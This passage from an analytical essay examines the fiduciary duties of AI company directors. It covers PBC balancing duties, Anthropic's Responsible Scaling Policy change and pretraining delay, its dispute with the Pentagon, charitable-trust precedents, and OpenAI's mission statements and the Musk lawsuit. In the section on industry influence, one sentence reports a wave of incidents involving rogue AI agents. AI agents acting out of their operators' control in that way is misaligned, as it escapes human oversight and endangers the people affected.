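Other parts of the Code make the duty even more lenient. Owning stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest in decisions about the balance, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A director with 0.1% of the shares could therefore count as disinterested while voting on a delay that would cost that director $1 million. Under the rules on personal liability, a director with no conflict who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise, so a company can excuse that director from paying damages.

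Under section 367, only the larger stockholders can sue over the balance. The company must report to all its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, including facts about whether it met the objectives its board set. It need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require that, so the public may lack both the right to sue and the information it would need to complain.

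### A delay that costs $1 billion

A company has a model ready to sell. Three more months of testing would cost stockholders $1 billion in profit and cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would do $30 billion of harm to people outside the company, so the delay would prevent $600 million of expected harm (2% of $30 billion). The directors also estimate that if they released the model now, the company would spend a tenth of the extra profit on safety research, which would prevent about $100 million of harm.

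Under a mission-only duty, the lost profit matters only through its effect on that research. The directors compare $600 million with $100 million and have to delay. They could release the model if they reasonably believed that delaying would do more damage to the mission, for example by handing the market to a careless rival, but not merely because investors wanted the money.

Under the balancing duty, directors can either release the model or delay it. Directors who count a dollar of harm to the public the same as a dollar of profit would release it, and directors who count the harm three times as heavily would delay. A court would have no reason to prefer one board to the other. If the tests had shown that an accident was almost certain, releasing the model might fail even this lenient standard, but stockholders would still have to sue.

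A company can also combine the two duties by telling its directors to balance the mission with stockholders' interests in general, but to consider only the mission on questions of safety. OpenAI agreed to such a rule in 2025. Under this rule, the directors in the example would have to delay the model, but could consider stockholders' interests when they later set its price.

| Decision | Mission-only duty | Balancing | Balancing, with a mission-only rule for safety |
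|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, because testing prevents more harm than the money would | Required | Permitted | Required |
| Release, because stockholders would lose $1 billion | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Delay, giving stockholders' losses no weight of their own | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Release without looking at the test results | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Raise the price later, only to repay stockholders | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

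The combined duty depends on what counts as a safety question. Delaying a release because of test results clearly counts. Giving the testing team fewer computers in the annual budget, months earlier, might not count, although it could determine how much the directors know when the model is ready.

### Whether commercial strength has served safety

If the balancing view is right, strong sales should let a company be more cautious, and its rivals should follow its example. Anthropic is the best test because it has made this argument most openly. Its record in 2026 is mixed.

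In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on the safeguards that increasingly dangerous models require. Earlier versions committed the company to hold a model back if the safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, its commitment to delay depends partly on whether it has a lead over them. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but the change is a difficulty for the view that managers should also weigh commercial success, because competition led Anthropic to promise less even though it was already one of the strongest companies in the field.

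According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model at about the same time, from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. A weaker company might not have been able to hold the model back.

There is also some evidence of influence over the industry. By early September more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw recent training pauses at the two companies as a direct result of the letter. But a wave of incidents involving rogue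 AI agents had prompted the letter, so it is hard to say how much any company's commercial position contributed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and restated the aim of building carefully while succeeding commercially. He also acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had listed its shares only eleven days earlier. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 internal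 security flaws, and had built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

Outside forecasters thought the delay itself would achieve much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If it kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, the forecasters expect that AI research would be fully automated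 about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

These estimates measure lost time, so they leave out whatever the extra staff and better security achieve. That work is the stronger evidence for the balancing view, because a struggling company would lack the money and skilled people to do it. However, outsiders cannot easily check that work, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date.

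The stock market's reaction bears on the claim that investors will abandon a company that puts safety ahead of speed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The stock sale is better evidence, since investors had read that warning and still bought $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. However, they were buying into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must give their interests some weight, so the sale does not show that they would have paid as much for a company with a mission-only duty.

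Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. TheZvi judges that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, which fits the events of 2026 fairly well.

### When permission to balance becomes priority for profit

Critics of the balancing view expect that directors who are allowed to weigh profit will end up putting it first. The Code permits directors to favour either side, but stockholders, who mostly want profit, normally elect them and can remove them. Directors also often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law" push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. It conceded that becoming a PBC gives directors freedom to balance interests without making them answerable to anyone else, and it created its trust partly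 for that reason.

After the 2025 restructuring, Not For Private Gain took a similar view of OpenAI. It said that how the company used its new structure might matter more than the legal terms, and listed five indicators for the public to watch over the following year.

Weiss goes further and doubts that formal control protects the mission even when the controllers care only about it. Venture capitalists usually pay in stages, so a startup that has spent most of its cash must satisfy them to get more. If they refuse, other investors may take the refusal as a bad sign. A large technology company can supply computing power as well as money, as Microsoft did for OpenAI. Founders have leverage too, because investors and staff may follow them if they leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft announced that it would hire him to lead a new AI team, and some investors considered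 writing their holdings down to zero.

Weiss uses a small model to show how such pressure affects a controller who wants only what is best for society. In the model, a startup has almost run out of money. It could add a safety feature that would raise its product's value to society by 10 points and make it slightly less profitable, but its investor will cut off funding unless it releases the product immediately. If the product is worth 5 points to society without the feature, the controller releases it, because the alternative is no product at all, and society gets 5 points instead of 15. If the product is worth minus 5 without the feature, the controller refuses and the company closes, so society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. The threat makes no difference only when the product would be harmful even with the feature.

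A mission-only duty would not have helped in either case, because the controller was already trying to serve the mission. Weiss thinks that only a "fundamentalist" who put minimising risk above everything else could completely resist such pressure, and that society would be worse off with such people in charge because they would also block useful products.

The investor's threat works because the startup has no other source of money. If the startup had a year's cash in the bank, the same controller could finish the feature and release the better product. A mission controller therefore has a good reason to want the company to be profitable, and a director with a mission-only duty could act on that reason too.

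## The case for weighing national interests as well

Managers can value their country's strength, like their company's profits, either because it helps the mission or for its own sake. The usual arguments for weighing national interests support the first much better than the second.

### Why it might matter which country leads

Advanced AI already affects national security. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and a model that finds flaws in software can help a government protect its power grid or help an attacker shut it down. Managers who control a company that builds such models make decisions with military consequences, even if their founding documents never mention defence.

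A safety body can also harm its own cause by slowing only the developers it can influence. An American foundation may control an American company, but it has no power over a Chinese one. If it holds back a careful developer at home, a less careful one abroad may build the most powerful systems first.

Public funders have a further reason to weigh national interests. The UK's AI Security Institute, which pays for safety research, is part of a government department. It spends taxpayers' money and answers to ministers, so it may properly consider how a grant would help Britain. Private charities receive tax relief, but this does not give their country a similar claim, because the relief supports their charitable purposes.

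### Security as a means, advantage as an aim

Suppose a careful American company and a less careful foreign rival are both close to finishing a very powerful system, and only the first system finished will matter. The American system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it now, and a 3% chance after six more months of work. The rival's system has a 10% chance. If the American company releases now, the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 6%.

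If the delay raised the rival's chance of winning to 50%, the overall risk would be 6.5%, and a director who cared only about humanity should release. If it raised that chance only to 30%, the risk would fall to 5.1%, and the same director should delay. Releasing and delaying are equally risky when the rival's chance is about 43%.

The calculation would be the same if the reckless rival were a domestic company. If the rival is instead careful and its system also has a 3% risk, delay lowers the overall risk to 3% whoever wins, so the mission requires delay. A director who wanted America to lead for its own sake would still count the lost lead against delaying, and might release.

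Directors can therefore treat national security as a means to the mission and still hold the mission-only view, but this reasoning is easy to abuse. Nobody knows the rival's real chance of winning, and a director who wants to release can always guess that it is above 43%. By the same reasoning, a foreign board that thought the Americans careless would release early too, and both countries would end up with less tested systems.

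Pursuing national advantage as an aim needs a separate defence. One could argue that a company owes something to the country whose courts and armed forces protect it, or that an elected government has a better claim than a board to direct a dangerous technology. These are serious arguments about what citizens and companies owe, but they are weaker for fiduciaries, who hold their power only for the purpose stated in the governing document.

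### Security specialists on the boards

In June 2025 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and had spent four years on a board that advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said the appointment addressed "the growing intersection between AI capabilities and geopolitical risks", and called support for democracy and global stability a core part of its mission. Amodei added that democratic nations had to keep the lead in responsible AI development for the sake of global security and the common good. His argument still treats that lead as a means to those ends, and it concerns a group of countries, not America alone.

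The trust moved further in this direction in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, said it needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition. Two founding trustees left at the same time: Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism.

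OpenAI had made a similar choice in June 2024, when Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined its board and the board's safety committee.

This kind of expertise does not change a director's duty of loyalty. A retired general may warn colleagues that a foreign intelligence service is likely to steal a model, and the board should listen. But a general who votes for a contract only because the armed forces want it would be dividing their loyalty.

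### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

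Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. But the company also appealed to its mission, saying that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

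On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

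Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the first designation and the wider bans unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the statute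 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The dispute was still open in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence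 work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no known role in the dispute. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations mentions Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but no trustees. The trustees may have given advice in private, since advising the company's leaders is part of their job.

A mission-only director could easily defend the refusal, although it was expensive. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the balancing view, the company could have either refused or accepted.

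Weighing the national interest gives no clear answer, because Hegseth and Amodei disagreed about what it was. Hegseth thought the country needed unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful military purpose. Amodei thought that a few uses of AI would "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". A manager who wants to weigh the national interest has to decide whether to accept the government's account of it as final. Accepting it means dropping any safety limit that an official calls dangerous, while rejecting it means that an unelected board replaces the government's judgment with its own, which is roughly what Hegseth accused Anthropic of doing.

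Some of the Pentagon's supporters cite Anthropic's own warnings in arguing against it. A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and pointed to the company's statements about the threats from frontier AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The reasoning is presumably that the more dangerous a technology is, the stronger the government's claim to control it. That is a good argument for legislation, and managers would have to obey a valid law whatever their views, but it is a weaker argument for expecting a board to give way before any law requires it.

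### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since June 2025. Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced a new agreement to supply the department with AI. Altman said the agreement reflected two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. In an internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater".

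OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety questions may or may not cover a military contract. If it does, the directors could still defend the contract by arguing that the armed forces will use some company's model and that a careful supplier is better for humanity than a careless one, but not by arguing that America needs the best weapons. If the contract counts as an ordinary business decision, they could also consider the revenue.

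### The miners' pension fund

The closest legal precedents for favouring one's own country concern British miners' pensions and American chocolate. In the English case *Cowan v Scargill* (decided in April 1984, reported in 1985), the union's trustees, including its president, Arthur Scargill, wanted the mineworkers' pension scheme to invest only in Britain and to avoid industries that competed with coal. The trustees appointed by the National Coal Board disagreed, and the deadlocked trustees went to court (Pensions Archive, *why do pension schemes invest?*, 2025).

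The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against the union's trustees. According to the summary in *Cowan v Scargill and Others*, he found that they were trying to carry out union policy, and that "mere assertions" of concern for the beneficiaries did not change this. Because the trust existed to provide pensions, the beneficiaries' best interests were normally financial. The trustees had argued that investing at home would help the coal industry and therefore the miners. Megarry thought any such benefit to the people drawing pensions was too speculative and remote.

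A foundation director who favours a national champion for humanity's sake would face the same question about remoteness. They would need evidence that this company's lead, at this time, makes a catastrophe less likely. Such evidence might exist, because which developer leads could affect AI safety far more than one pension fund's investments affected British coal.

*Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* notes that some later critics find no authority for the decision, and that the Law Commission, which reviews English law, has suggested it could be disregarded. Most of the criticism concerns ethical investment. The finding about union policy is easier to defend, since a trustee who carries out an outside body's policy is serving that body instead of the beneficiaries, even if the policy is good.

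The British government later tried to bring national policy into pension investment. In 2016 its guidance told local government pension schemes not to pursue boycotts that conflicted with British foreign or defence policy. The UK Supreme Court held by three to two in *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (2020) that the minister had no power to impose this restriction. Parliament gave ministers that power in 2022.

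### The Hershey sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a charitable trust that supports a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The trust controlled the Hershey company and had more than half its wealth in the company's shares. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell control so that the school would depend less on one business. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then running for governor, sued to stop them.

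Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust and that a sale would eliminate jobs in the area. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its own purpose, and that the trust deed named only the school. A judge blocked the sale in September, citing the "symbiotic relationship" between the school, the company and the community, and adding that the trust's income already exceeded the school's expenses. Two weeks later the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion bid from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

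Not For Private Gain cited the case while arguing that managers should serve the mission alone, but the judge's concern for local workers makes it an awkward precedent for that argument.

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost of blocking the sale. They used an event study, which separates the effect of news on a share price from the movement of the whole market. They measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500 index over the previous 100 trading days. They used this to predict the shares' return on each important date, then subtracted the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

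| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Trustees plan a sale | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge blocks the sale | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Trustees have abandoned the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

In a study of one company, ordinary volatility can look like an effect, so Klick and Sitkoff compared these results with Hershey's returns on 600 randomly chosen days. The July and later September results remained highly significant, but the result for the judge's order did not meet the usual 5% threshold. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on 25 July, and adjusting for this reduced Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%.

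Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million of the trust's. These figures look too high because Klick and Sitkoff apply the 25.5% rise to the company's value of $10.7 billion after the shares had risen, although the percentage measures a rise from the previous day's price. Using the earlier value gives about $2.2 billion in total and nearly $700 million for the trust.

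Even the smaller figures are large, but they measure only what investors expected to gain. Part of it might have come from better management, and part from closing local factories, which would have moved money from workers to shareholders. The loss to the children is also uncertain. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, so its trustees might not have spent another $700 million on teaching more children. Klick and Sitkoff think the surplus made it easy for politicians to use the trust for local ends.

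Pennsylvania then changed its law, and since November 2002 trustees of a charitable trust have had to consider an asset's "special relationship" with the community and its economic importance there. If they control a public company that the trust's founder donated, they must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary to protect the company's viability and the trust's assets, or to avoid harming the trust's purpose. Hershey's trustees have a duty to the school (Fortune, 2016), but the statute also requires them to consider the town.

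An attorney general who stops a foundation from neglecting its mission may also press it to favour the people who elect him. This is a problem for the mission-only view, which relies heavily on attorneys general. A governor or president could likewise press an AI foundation to favour national industry.

### One country and all of humanity

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California is a mild example of this mixture. Its recitals, the opening statements that give background, mention the company's headquarters and jobs in the state. Recitals do not normally create obligations, but the attorney general, Rob Bonta, publicly counted OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won, alongside the protection of charitable assets and safety.

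Keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California could serve its mission if it makes the state's supervision easier, but keeping jobs there for their own sake does not. The mission is to benefit all of humanity, and Californians are about half of 1% of it, while Americans as a whole are only about 4%. Directors who care about everyone already count Americans' safety and prosperity, so giving the national interest additional weight means counting Americans twice.

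Founders can avoid the conflict by writing a national purpose into the governing document, much as Beryl Buck's will specified Marin County. English law recognises promoting the efficiency of the armed forces as a charitable purpose. However, the statement of public benefit in Anthropic's certificate mentions humanity but not democracy or any country. The "core pillar" in Fontaine's announcement can therefore bind the managers only if a purpose outside the certificate can bind them.

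## Whether unwritten purposes bind

People have found several aims, including support for democracy, in an AI organisation's history but not in its certificate. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, told a federal court that it had to remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source (free for anyone to inspect and reuse). Similar reasoning can favour commercial aims. If a foundation's mission depends on an AI company, its managers might have an implied duty to keep that company solvent and competitive.

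### Promises and certainty

The best reason to enforce an unwritten purpose is that people relied on it. Founders rarely show donors a certificate of incorporation when raising money. They publish blog posts and answer emails, and donors decide based on those. If only the certificate counted, founders could promise openness in public, file a vague purpose with the state, and keep the money when they changed their minds. OpenAI's founders knew such promises were valuable. In January 2018, co-founder Greg Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try to remain a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

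The best reason to enforce only the text is certainty. A director who joins a foundation today can read its certificate in a few minutes but cannot know what a founder told a donor ten years ago. One donor may also have given money because the research would be open, and another because dangerous results would stay secret. Managers could not obey both understandings and might choose whichever suited them. In a related argument, OpenAI (2025) said in a court motion against Musk that every charitable gift comes with public statements about the charity's mission, so a donor who claims a special trust has to show a restriction particular to that gift.

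Certainty is a weaker reason to follow only the written purpose when that purpose is as broad as "benefiting all of humanity", because the founders' letters may be more precise than the certificate.

California's courts start with the text and then consider other evidence. When a corporation becomes the trustee of a charitable trust, the courts "look first to its charter", according to *Brown v. Memorial Nat. Home Foundation* (on Justia). Two later cases show how much the other evidence can add.

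### The osteopathic college

The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopathy emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and treatment by manipulation. In 1961 most of the trustees decided to turn the college into an ordinary medical school. They dropped "osteopathic" from its name and applied for approval from the mainstream profession. Three trustees sued the other 23.

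Both sides could cite the college's written purpose. According to the opinion in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, available on Justia, the articles of incorporation described an osteopathic college that would teach every branch of learning about health, present or future. The majority of the trustees relied on the reference to every branch. In 1964 the California Supreme Court held that, if the complaint was true, the college's main purpose was to train osteopaths, and it could teach ordinary medicine only as far as that was useful in training them.

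According to the complaint, the college's trustees had also told the public and the profession that it was dedicated to osteopathy, and had collected donations, scholarship funds and research grants on that basis. The court said that a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them. The attorney general had declined to act because he thought the change would not harm the public interest. The court called that test "clearly incorrect", since a charity does not fulfil its trust just by spending the money on something good.

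*Holt* is a weaker precedent for implied purposes than it may look. The trial judge dismissed the case before hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court revived it without finding that the trustees had breached a trust. The articles also contained the word "osteopathic", so the appeals to donors supported one reading of an ambiguous text, and nobody was trying to enforce a purpose that the text left out.

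An AI charity could easily face the same problem. Suppose its certificate refers only to "AI safety", and for ten years it raises money for research on keeping powerful models under human control. Its board then decides to spend everything on filters for offensive language. Both activities fit the certificate's wording, but under *Holt* the appeals to donors would count heavily against the board. Anthropic's statement that support for democracy is a core part of its mission could also count, though less heavily. It might help to show that "the long-term benefit of humanity" includes democracy, but it would not create a separate duty to support democracy.

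### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital, a Catholic charity in Los Angeles, had run a hospital since 1927. In 1971, when it was in financial difficulty, its board leased the building to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent that would rise to $1 million a year. The charity planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected that the charity existed to run a hospital.

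The board had a reasonable argument from the text of the articles, which listed several purposes, including medical treatment "of every kind" and acts of Christian charity among the sick. Clinics would serve both. The trial judge accepted the lease, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 1977. According to Justia's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the court noted that the charity's name described a hospital, that the articles never mentioned clinics, and that the other activities all presupposed a working hospital. The charity could do many other things, but it had to keep running a hospital.

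The court then considered the charity's conduct. The charity had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and asked the public for money for it. The court held that such acts "further bind" the charity to its main purpose. The judges had already said that the articles alone were enough, so the long conduct only strengthened their reading of the text. They did not decide whether conduct could create a purpose by itself.

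In the same case, the courts rejected an alleged unwritten obligation. The religious order whose sisters had worked at the hospital claimed $16 million for their past services. The hospital's board unanimously accepted the claim and settled it by promising $200 a month to every sister in the order over 70, including those who had never worked there. The courts struck down the settlement because the hospital had paid whatever the order asked for at the time, and both sides had treated the rest of the work as a gift. Managers therefore cannot create a past obligation for a charity by agreeing later that it must have existed.

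This makes an implied duty to keep a company solvent hard to defend. The court gave the hospital's board a choice between running a hospital and surrendering the assets to the charity's successors, so the institution's survival was not a purpose in its own right. The directors of an AI foundation may rescue a company because the mission needs it. If the mission would do better without the company, *Queen of Angels* gives them no reason to save it. OpenAI's early promises would not help investors who claimed that they had relied on promises too. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they "should never expect a profit".

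### Conditions on a gift

A donor can also create a binding purpose by attaching a condition to a gift. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, says that a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's terms. The donor claimed that UCLA had not hired anyone qualified, and a California court allowed the donor to sue.

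The conditions in that case were in a written agreement, though not in the charity's articles, and covered only one gift. If a donor gives an AI charity $5 million for open research, the charity must spend that money on open research but may keep the results of its other work secret. To bind the whole organisation, a donor would have to show that the charity accepted a much wider condition, and it would be strange for a board to accept one without recording it.

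Section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code also requires a charity to use donations for the purposes it declared when it asked for them. OpenAI argued that this law only restates existing trust principles, that only the attorney general can enforce it, and that it does not cover appeals to an organisation's own members. Musk was a member of OpenAI until February 2018. If OpenAI is right about members, the statute protects a stranger who gives $50 through a website but not a founder who gives millions. The distinction makes some sense, because a founder can get promises written down.

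### OpenAI's statements of purpose

OpenAI has described its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, its Charter and its annual tax returns, and the wording differs.

| Document | Purpose | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, December 2015 | Fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that benefits the public; seek to make it open source "when applicable" | Operative until April 2020 |
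| Charter, 2018 | Make sure AGI benefits everyone; stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI first | A public statement of principles; evidence of what the certificate means |
| Certificate, April 2020 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit "when applicable" | Operative from April 2020 |
| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity", with no need to generate a financial return | Reports to the tax authority; evidence only |
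| Tax return for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Report to the tax authority; evidence only |

The certificate is the operative document because it creates the corporation and defines its purpose. In California, the purposes it declares also put all of a charity's assets in trust, even when donors don't say how to use their money. The 2020 amendment removed the reference to open source. Under *Holt*, a charity must use money for the purposes for which it received it, so donations made before April 2020 may still be subject to the 2015 wording. That would not help a donor much, because the corporation had promised only to "seek to" open its technology "when applicable", and a board that thought a model too dangerous to publish could easily comply without publishing it.

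The Charter's promise to stop competing is much more specific than anything in the certificate. It could help a judge decide what "benefits all of humanity" requires, and people who donated after reading it could say they relied on it. But OpenAI rewrote its certificate two years after publishing the Charter and left the promise out, which suggests the board wanted a policy it could revise rather than a permanent duty. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the Charter in 2025, but that was a term of their agreement and did not depend on any implied purpose.

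OpenAI has changed its mission statement most often in its tax returns. In the first, for 2016, it said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared the wording year by year. OpenAI dropped the line about open sharing in 2018. It added "safely" to the mission in 2022, although it had mentioned safe AI in other sentences of earlier returns. The wording was the same in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. In the return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI cut the statement to one line without "safely". Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, linked the deletion to OpenAI's change into a business increasingly focused on profit.

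The deletion probably did not change the duties of OpenAI's directors. A tax return cannot amend a certificate, and the new line repeats the purpose in the operative 2020 certificate, which had never contained the word "safely". Willison points out that the statement still has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity deserves its exemption. It can also be evidence in court, as the hospital's tax statements were in *Queen of Angels*. An attorney general could cite the older returns, or even the new one, since OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a longer description of the year's activities.

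The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which may be the greater loss. A director can argue that the shorter mission still covers safety, because AI must be safe in order to benefit humanity. The director would find it harder to argue that the shorter mission also implies that money must not drive decisions.

### What Musk gave and what he was told

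Musk's lawsuit was the best chance so far for a court to decide whether promises outside the certificate bound OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives the fullest account of the evidence.

Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020. His $38 million was more than a quarter of all the donations OpenAI received in those years. All of it reached OpenAI indirectly, at first through another charity, YC.org, and later through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that takes ownership of the money and lets the donor recommend where it goes.

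The founders had agreed in 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. By 2017 they thought donations would never pay for AGI. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September Musk told the others either to leave and do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through a colleague.

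Brockman's private notes from November are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. He wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social aim.) He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

In March 2018, soon after Musk left the board, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial venture. In an email, he wondered whether its big donors knew, because he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft later became a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, and the judge cited the email as evidence that the company may have known of a breach. The email also suggests that an executive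 at another company thought OpenAI's donors had not expected such a venture.

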